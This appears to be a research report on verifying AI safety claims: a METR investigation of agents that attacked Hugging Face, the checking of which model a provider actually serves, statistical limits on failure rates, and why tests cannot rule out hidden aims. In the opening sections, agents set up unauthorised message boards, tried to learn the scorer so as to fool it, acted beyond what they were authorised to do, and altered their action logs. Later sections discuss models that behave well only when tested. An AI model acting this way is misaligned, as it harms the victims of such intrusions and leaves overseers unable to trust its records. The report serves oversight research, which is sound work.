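METR could estimate these percentages because it had two records of the same events. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. In the final set, it found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and probably the right agent for six more. Measuring what was missing this way requires both the messages and the transcripts.

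Even then, investigators can mistake a failed search for a missing record. In the smaller set, METR traced three of 15 messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and found six of them.

The messages alone showed the scale of the cooperation and its main subjects. The reasoning mattered more for establishing the motive. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early coverage by The Decoder had described them as breaking into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercises. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

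The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. A log of actions alone would not have ruled out that they had misunderstood their instructions.

METR was more cautious about what it did not find. Agents often reasoned about evading automatic checks but very rarely about hiding from people, and METR said its scans could not rule out stronger examples. The AISI results on control over reasoning are another reason for caution. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

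In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had altered the record of actions. METR discovered this only on its third visit because an earlier search for deception had missed it. The alterations it found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to find. METR found no sign that agents tried to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer, so the reasoning provided some check on the record of actions.

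### Which claims fail first

When records are missing, the first claim investigators can no longer support is that nothing similar happened before, because it requires complete records of everything the model did over a long period. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July while fixing a security problem. The only transcript METR saw from before that date showed agents already communicating in June. OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator with only the main set of transcripts, which began on 7 July, could easily have missed all of this.

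A developer that reports no incidents also has to show what it monitored. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would detect an agent acting without permission, and whether the monitors can be trusted. If any of these checks fails, "we detected no incidents" may be true and still be weak evidence that none occurred.

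Claims about how often something happened weaken next, usually to a minimum. AISI tells readers to treat its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss cases. Scaling a count up to allow for missing records works only if those records resemble the rest. If an investigator finds 12 cases in a random 30% of runs, 40 is a reasonable estimate for the whole. OpenAI selected METR's first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so scaling up from them would have exaggerated how many agents took part. A minimum can still be enough to act on if even a few cases would be too many.

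Each kind of missing evidence tends to weaken a different part of a causal explanation. Without readable reasoning, investigators lose most of the evidence about motive, and without logs, they lose the sequence of events. Without training records, it is hard to say where the behaviour came from. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of where the behaviour came from, so even with 1,300 transcripts, METR could explain what the agents were trying to do but not how they had become willing to do it.

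The claim that an incident happened is much better supported, because the victim often has its own records. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and METR's transcripts matched that account. A single authentic transcript can also show that a model is capable of something, even if all the others are missing. It is harder to know whether that finding applies to the model now in use. The regulator in the invented case faced this problem when the provider updated the model. A version number from the provider would not have solved it, because the regulator could not have verified the number.

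## How can an evaluator tell that the tested model is the one in use?

A provider can replace a model's weights, run several versions at once, or give the same weights new instructions, all without changing the name or version number that customers see. An evaluator who tested the model in March therefore needs a reason to think the findings apply to the system in use in June.

### What one name can cover

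Providers often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. This slightly alters the model's outputs. A provider under heavy load may also route requests to a less busy variant, perhaps one with different training. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes both practices and warns that even subtle changes might affect safety. Providers often don't tell customers about such changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed changes that would alter the outputs.

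The weights are also only part of the system. In a 2025 blog post, Grace Kind lists four things a customer might want to verify: the input reached the model unaltered, the provider used the requested settings, the right model ran, and the output came back unaltered. A new standing instruction changes the input and a new filter changes the output, so either can cause the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues describe. The developer's staff may also use a newer or less restricted version that no outsider has examined and that tests of the public service do not cover.

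### Fingerprints and attested hardware

The simplest strong check is to compare the cryptographic hash of the model file the evaluator tested with that of the file on the serving machine. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. The check takes little computation because a computer only has to read each file once.

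A matching hash doesn't show which file is running. A provider could keep publishing the correct hash while serving a different file, so the evaluator needs access to the serving machine or some other way to link the replies to the file. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because light compression and a complete replacement both change the hash. Changing the standing instructions or filter settings doesn't change the hash of the weights, so the evaluator should ask for hashes of those too.

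Hardware attestation can help show that the model in use is the one that was tested. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the approved software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed result covers the weights too.

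Cai and colleagues note that hardware attestation slows a model down much less than cryptographic proof does, but the provider needs suitable hardware and has to agree to use it. The evaluator also has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, and a provider physically controls its own chips. Attesting one machine also doesn't show that the provider sends every request to it.

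### Proof that particular weights produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a specific set of weights produced an individual reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, that uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was carried out correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so a developer can keep them secret.

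The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights. For each request it can then produce a proof that those weights generated the reply, and anyone with the commitment can check it on an ordinary processor. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

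| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one H100 |
| Sending a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times the chip time |

Such proofs have become faster quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best ones were thousands of times slower than running the model normally and called them infeasible for large models. The only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of chip time for the same amount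 of text.

Proving every reply would still take too much computation for a busy service, but an evaluator may only need to check a sample. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has answered. An evaluator could therefore wait until the provider has sent its replies before choosing which ones to check. Suppose a provider secretly answers 10% of requests with another model. If the evaluator picks 30 replies at random, the chance that at least one came from the substitute is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a model like Maverick, 30 proofs of full-length requests would take about five minutes on one chip.

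FlashProve does not show that the committed model is safe or that it is the model in an evaluator's report. To establish that the models match, the evaluator must have tested against the same commitment. Even compression matters for this match. Anthropic ran its benchmark on weights stored in four bits each, and a proof about those weights does not show that test results from the full-precision version apply to them. The evaluator also needs to know the complete input, including any standing instructions the provider adds, and must check filters and connected tools separately.

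Razzaq reports that the prototype is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for most tests of AI agents. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the proved protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Recomputing a sample

An evaluator with the weights and good records can check some replies by running the model again. The provider records the input, settings, random seed and output of each request, and a trusted machine reruns a random sample of the requests. Matching outputs are good evidence that the approved model produced those replies. Each check costs about as much as the original run, plus the expense of a machine that both sides trust with secret weights.

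Different chips round numbers differently, so the same model can give slightly different outputs on two machines. The evaluator has to tolerate small differences, which might let a lightly modified model pass. Recomputation also misses any request the provider didn't record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating runs on several different trusted machines, physically monitoring the data centre and accounting for its computing resources, which could expose unrecorded work. Its design can restrict a data centre to approved models, so it could also cover internal versions that customers never see, but this is a much larger undertaking than checking a public service.

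### Comparing two sets of replies

If the provider won't cooperate, the evaluator can compare replies from the service with replies from a reference model. Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same source. Their main experiments worked as follows:

1. Collect the samples. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked each model to continue them. With ten replies per passage, this gave 250 from the reference and 250 from the model under test, each up to 50 tokens long.
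2. Measure similarity. For two replies to the same prompt, the score *k* is the number of positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate a distance. If *p* and *p′* are reference replies and *q* and *q′* are replies from the service, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p′*)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q′*)] − 2·E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

E means the average. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two service replies at 14, and a reference reply and a service reply at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

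4. Find out how often chance alone would produce such a distance. In a permutation test, the evaluator pools the 500 replies, shuffles them into two new sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the *p*-value is about 0.008. Gao and colleagues mostly drew extra samples from the reference model instead, but shuffling showed the same trends.

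The evaluator flags the model if the *p*-value is below a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, which was 5% in these experiments. The test's power is the chance that it flags a model that has changed. Median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), so in a typical case the test missed the change nearly a quarter of the time. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

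Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples. After one pass through the examples, the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. An evaluator may therefore be able to detect an unannounced update even with prompts unrelated to the update's purpose.

When a stricter version of the test, with a 1% threshold, was applied to 31 commercial services in summer 2024, 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

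A flag shows that outputs have changed but not whether they have become worse, so an evaluator who gets one still has to rerun the safety tests. Across the Llama services, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed.

The method needs a reference for comparison. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model, but an earlier sample from the same service can serve as the reference. An evaluator should therefore save several hundred replies to ordinary prompts on the day of testing, when doing so costs almost nothing. Comparing them with later replies can show whether the service has changed since the test, but not whether the evaluator received the same model as everyone else that day.

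### Substitutes that are harder to catch

Researchers have since tested such methods against providers that try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues found that classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed copy, although earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart. The two-sample test detected 8-bit compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Asking a model what it was revealed little beyond its family and developer, and often not even that if the model had a standing instruction to claim another identity.

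A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Evaluators can make this harder by writing new prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and sending them from accounts the provider can't link to the evaluators. The probabilities a model assigns to each token offer a stronger check than text alone, but not every provider reveals them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the top 20 for each token and Anthropic returned none.

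Honest providers also make testing harder, because they choose different settings and rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to ignore such variation. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply is under that model. The auditor then adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch and counts the replies that remain very surprising. The threshold is set by doing the same with genuine replies under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

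Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect 10% substitution when calibrated for the same range of honest settings. The new test often did, but its success depended on how closely the substitute resembled the claimed model. These are its results when a provider of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered 10% of 200 requests with something else:

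| Substitute | Detected, short replies with fixed settings | Detected, ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different architecture | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the most worrying for a safety evaluator, who often needs to know whether a developer is still serving an older release. Under ordinary settings, the detection rate reached only 7% even when a quarter of the replies came from the older release.

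These tests were also built to catch providers that overcharge, so they are meant to ignore some changes that matter for safety. *API-TAIL* counts a default standing instruction as legitimate variation, but such an instruction can change whether a model refuses a dangerous request. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged 78% of replaced models, 8% of small changes to the randomness setting, and 61% of large changes in how much reasoning the model did. The paper classes the reasoning changes as honest adjustments, but an evaluator measuring dangerous abilities would want to know about them. For safety work, a plain comparison with saved replies may be more useful than a test that filters out honest changes, even though the comparison will flag more changes.

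In tests of a model's identity, as in other black-box tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models, and found that replies one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed statistically from the official model's. The paper warns against treating a pass as certification that a service supplies the advertised model, since the test covers only the samples tested. Outsiders often have even less evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers auditors who cannot control prompts or settings and must judge from summaries of a model's reasoning.

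### Wording a finding and deciding when it expires

If evaluators have only the developer's word that the tested model is the one in use, they should state this in the report's conclusion. For example, they might write: "Between 3 and 14 November, the service offered as Model X gave no useful help in our tests, with the instructions and filters then in place. The developer states that customers receive the same system. We did not verify this." The broader claim "Model X does not give useful help with weapons" would go beyond the evidence. If evaluators ran a statistical comparison, they should report the result and how likely the test was to detect the changes that matter most, because finding no difference means little if the test would have missed a switch to the previous release.

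The report should also list the changes that would make the finding no longer apply to the current service, such as new weights, different compression, or any change to the instructions, filters or tools. The developer can agree to announce these changes in advance, and hashes or attestation can show whether it did so.

An evaluator who doesn't check for changes may never hear about one, so the finding also needs an expiry date. No source establishes how long it should last. A few weeks seems reasonable for a service that changes often, and a longer period is easier to defend if the evaluator keeps comparing new replies with the saved ones. But repeated testing can produce false alarms. Weekly tests with a 1% false-alarm rate would have about a 40% chance of flagging an unchanged service at least once in a year, if the tests were independent. After a flag, the evaluator should collect a larger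 sample and ask the developer what changed. Until one of these settles whether the service has changed, the evaluator should stop applying the old finding to it.

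## What failure rate can clean test results rule out?

Once an evaluator has confirmed that the tested model is the one in use, a clean run of tests puts an upper limit on how often the model fails, provided that the tests were independent of each other and resembled real use. Even then, a clean run does not show that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the result of one test tells the evaluator nothing about the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, the evaluator asks which failure rate would give the model only a 5% chance of a clean run:

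(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, which would mean up to 10,000 failures a day on a service with 10 million daily uses.

| Clean independent tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses |
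|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation but calls it a first approximation, since it ignores attackers who adapt and failures that cluster.

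A model that passes all 3,000 tests may fail far less often than once in 1,000 uses, or never, so the limit is not an estimate of its failure rate. The result means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. If the model had failed once in the 3,000 tests, the limit would have been about 0.16%.

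Most public test suites are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight suites, the largest with 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that does so once in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing such tests, because they work well for common harms. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of producing 299 clean results in a row, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many results, so a suite that is large enough to test for rude replies may be useless for testing whether a model helps with weapons.

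How many tests are enough also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 tests. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

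### Related tests count for less

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be worth about as much. If each family contains *m* prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, then

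effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose an evaluator's 3,000 prompts come from 300 families of ten. If all ten prompts in a family always give the same result, *ρ* is 1 and the effective sample size is 300, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1,580 and the limit is 0.19%. Kaur warns that the formula is approximate and recommends also reporting a limit from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

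Developers rarely publish enough information for readers to make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine of their reports and found that none described how test results were related. In one, Anthropic stated that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produced such a response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

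An expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each one to the model's last reply, has run one trial. That trial may still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose such a trial would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But the evaluator has to know how often the expert succeeds, so they need to try the same procedure on a model known to have the flaw. Developers often have such models but almost never report the success rate.

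### Tests that don't resemble real use

Clean tests, however many, cannot set an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs they do not cover. Suppose the tests represent 99% of real requests and the evaluator knows nothing about the other 1%. After 3,000 clean tests, the overall failure rate could still be about 1.1%, with nearly all the failures in the 1% that the tests do not represent. Running ten times as many tests would lower that upper limit only to 1.01%. A similar problem arises, even with realistic prompts, if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

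Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference is weak evidence about deliberate misuse, because the test writers were trying to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. To check whether they succeeded, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

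OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check their predictions.

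Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was about a factor of 20. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that depend on outside information, and think better engineering could fix many of them. Overall, the method did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

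Outside evaluators can use the method with public chat records, though the predictions are less accurate. Like any other sampling method, it can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which would still allow about 300 cases a day on the service with 10 million uses a day.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

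Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Civil aircraft systems often had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They calculated what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system should conclude after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

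*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To claim an even chance of it lasting a billion hours, an observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs about the system could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mainly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of the system lasting a million essentially has to believe the claim before testing starts.

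In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, the engineers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults tend to show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. A repair can also introduce new faults, so an AI developer who retrains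 a model after a failure can't assume that the earlier clean results still apply.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. At 10,000 short tests an hour, 3 million tests would take less than two weeks. Long agent tasks would take far more time and computing power, and someone or something has to judge every result correctly.

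Testing alone cannot show that catastrophes are rare enough, just as it could not for aircraft. Buhl and colleagues' safety case limits the risk to one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, supporting that limit with a clean record alone would take about 30 million years of operation.

A developer's good record with earlier models adds only a little support. If the developer has released *n* comparable systems and all of them met the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no earlier knowledge. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will fall short. They consider even this optimistic, because a new system may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

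### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something relevant before testing, but not enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the assessor state only the beliefs they can defend. Many sets of starting probabilities (priors) fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

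Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that some software fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The assessor wants to claim that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75% at exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate that the assessor's belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, where the claim is false but the failures are hardest to detect. After *n* clean independent tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

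0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

The assessor's confidence reaches 88% after 10,000 tests and 95% after about 20,500. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence, reaching 95% would have taken about 57,000 tests. An assessor who assumes nothing beforehand can never become confident, because the worst possible prior then puts all the probability on failure rates just above the claimed limit. The rule of three needs no starting belief, but it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true.

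Salako and Zhao then allow the assessor to doubt that the tests are independent, and find that a long enough run of clean results can *reduce* confidence. Even good software that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. If none fail, the tests may be too easy, or the process that checks the results may be missing failures.

This problem disappears if the software might have no faults, as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might. Salako and Zhao don't think fault-free software is realistic for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it seems no more realistic for language models. After a very long clean run, an evaluator would probably learn more by checking that the tests can catch a model known to fail than by running another million tests.

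*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to the chance that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what someone deciding on a release wants to know.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A test that records only passes and failures does not show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. It measures each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular harmful behaviour. A request that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

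The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test request, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests.

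Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the most dangerous 1% of requests, and one in 10,000 for the most dangerous 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent will shrink by a third again each time the requests become ten times rarer. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

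Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

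The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in deployment, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail badly even when the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. If a dangerous kind of request is rare, a small test set may contain none of them, and the line will describe only the safer kinds. In one of the paper's experiments, such requests made up 0.32% of all requests, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

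They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. Underestimating risk is a serious weakness in a safety forecast, although an offensive first word is a much simpler failure than helping a user with a weapon.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a small amount of this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they removed some safeguards in an experiment where a model had to protect a password, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

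Other researchers make rare failures more common during testing and then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the researchers alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version and sample replies from it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, each such reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

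This can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling takes about a million samples to reliably estimate the probability of a one in 100,000 event. Its method uses the model's internals to focus sampling on replies that are more likely to go wrong. Evaluators without access to the internals have fewer options, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimated how often models, including two frontier ones, would use extreme amounts of computation. All these methods still depend on the evaluator's choice of test requests.

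### What data from real use can add

After release, a developer no longer has to guess what users will ask, and the number of observations grows quickly. Littlewood and Strigini note that when engineers have shown a complex product to be extremely reliable, the evidence has come from many copies in use. Even then, a good record can end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

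One clean day on a service with 10 million uses would put the upper limit at three failures in ten million. This limit covers only failures the developer would notice. If monitoring catches one failure in five, the limit for all failures is five times as high. Like a test result, the record stops applying when the model or its users change.

The main drawback is that the developer can count failures only after people have been exposed to them. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would fail about 100 times on the first day if it were used 10 million times. That may be acceptable if the failure is an offensive reply, but not if a single failure could kill thousands of people. Limiting the service to 10,000 uses a day would reduce the harm, but collecting 3 million observations would then take 300 days, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

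Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real requests as they arrive. If that probability starts to rise, the developer may be able to restrict the model before it produces the harmful behaviour. Monitoring would give little warning of a dangerous kind of request that nobody had sent before.

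## Can good behaviour in tests show that a model has no hidden aims?

A limit on a model's failure rate holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. A model with a hidden aim, meaning a goal it conceals from its developer, would have a reason to behave differently in tests. It could act well whenever it suspected a test and pursue its goal the rest of the time. Its test record would then look just like that of a model with no such goal.

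### Why a pass is weak evidence

A test result is strong evidence when it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose 99% of models without a hidden aim would pass a test, but only 20% of models with one would. A model without a hidden aim is about five times as likely to pass, so a pass is useful evidence. If models with hidden aims conceal them well enough to pass 98% of the time, the ratio is about 1.01, and a pass should leave the evaluator's beliefs almost unchanged. More tests of the same kind add little, because a model that recognised one test will probably recognise the next.

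Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. Let θ and θ′ be two complete accounts of how a model would act in every situation. An evaluation can't distinguish them if

*P*(*D* | θ) = *P*(*D* | θ′) for every record *D* the evaluation could produce.

Suppose θ describes a model that always follows the rules, and θ′ describes one that follows them only when some signal, such as the style of the prompt, suggests that it is being tested. If the second model detects the signal in every test, the equation holds, and no analysis of the test record can tell the two models apart.

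The theorem doesn't require any intent to deceive. A model that had learned to behave well on test-like prompts, but not on others, would produce the same test results as a scheming model. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to show that such models can exist. The model complied perfectly when prompts explicitly signalled an evaluation, but not when they conveyed the same thing indirectly. This shows how easily someone can build such a model on purpose, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them.

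### Which claims behaviour can support

Seth and Sankarapu published their version of the argument in May 2026, with lawmakers in mind. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and developers mostly offer them test results. Better testing won't close this gap, they argue, because a model that suppresses a trait during a test can leave the same trace as a model without it. The division of claims mentioned earlier rests on this argument:

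| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain ability | Yes | The model can demonstrate it |
| Its bias or robustness stays within set bounds | Yes | Evaluators can measure it under specified conditions |
| It has no hidden objective | No | A model that hides one can pass |
| It does not deceive | No | Successful deception looks like honesty |

A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

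The second row is less secure than it appears in the table. An error rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is the assumption in dispute. The assumption is probably safe for arithmetic mistakes and the like, since a model has no obvious reason to add more carefully in a test. It is less safe for cheating or harmful advice, where a model may have learned what evaluators want to see.

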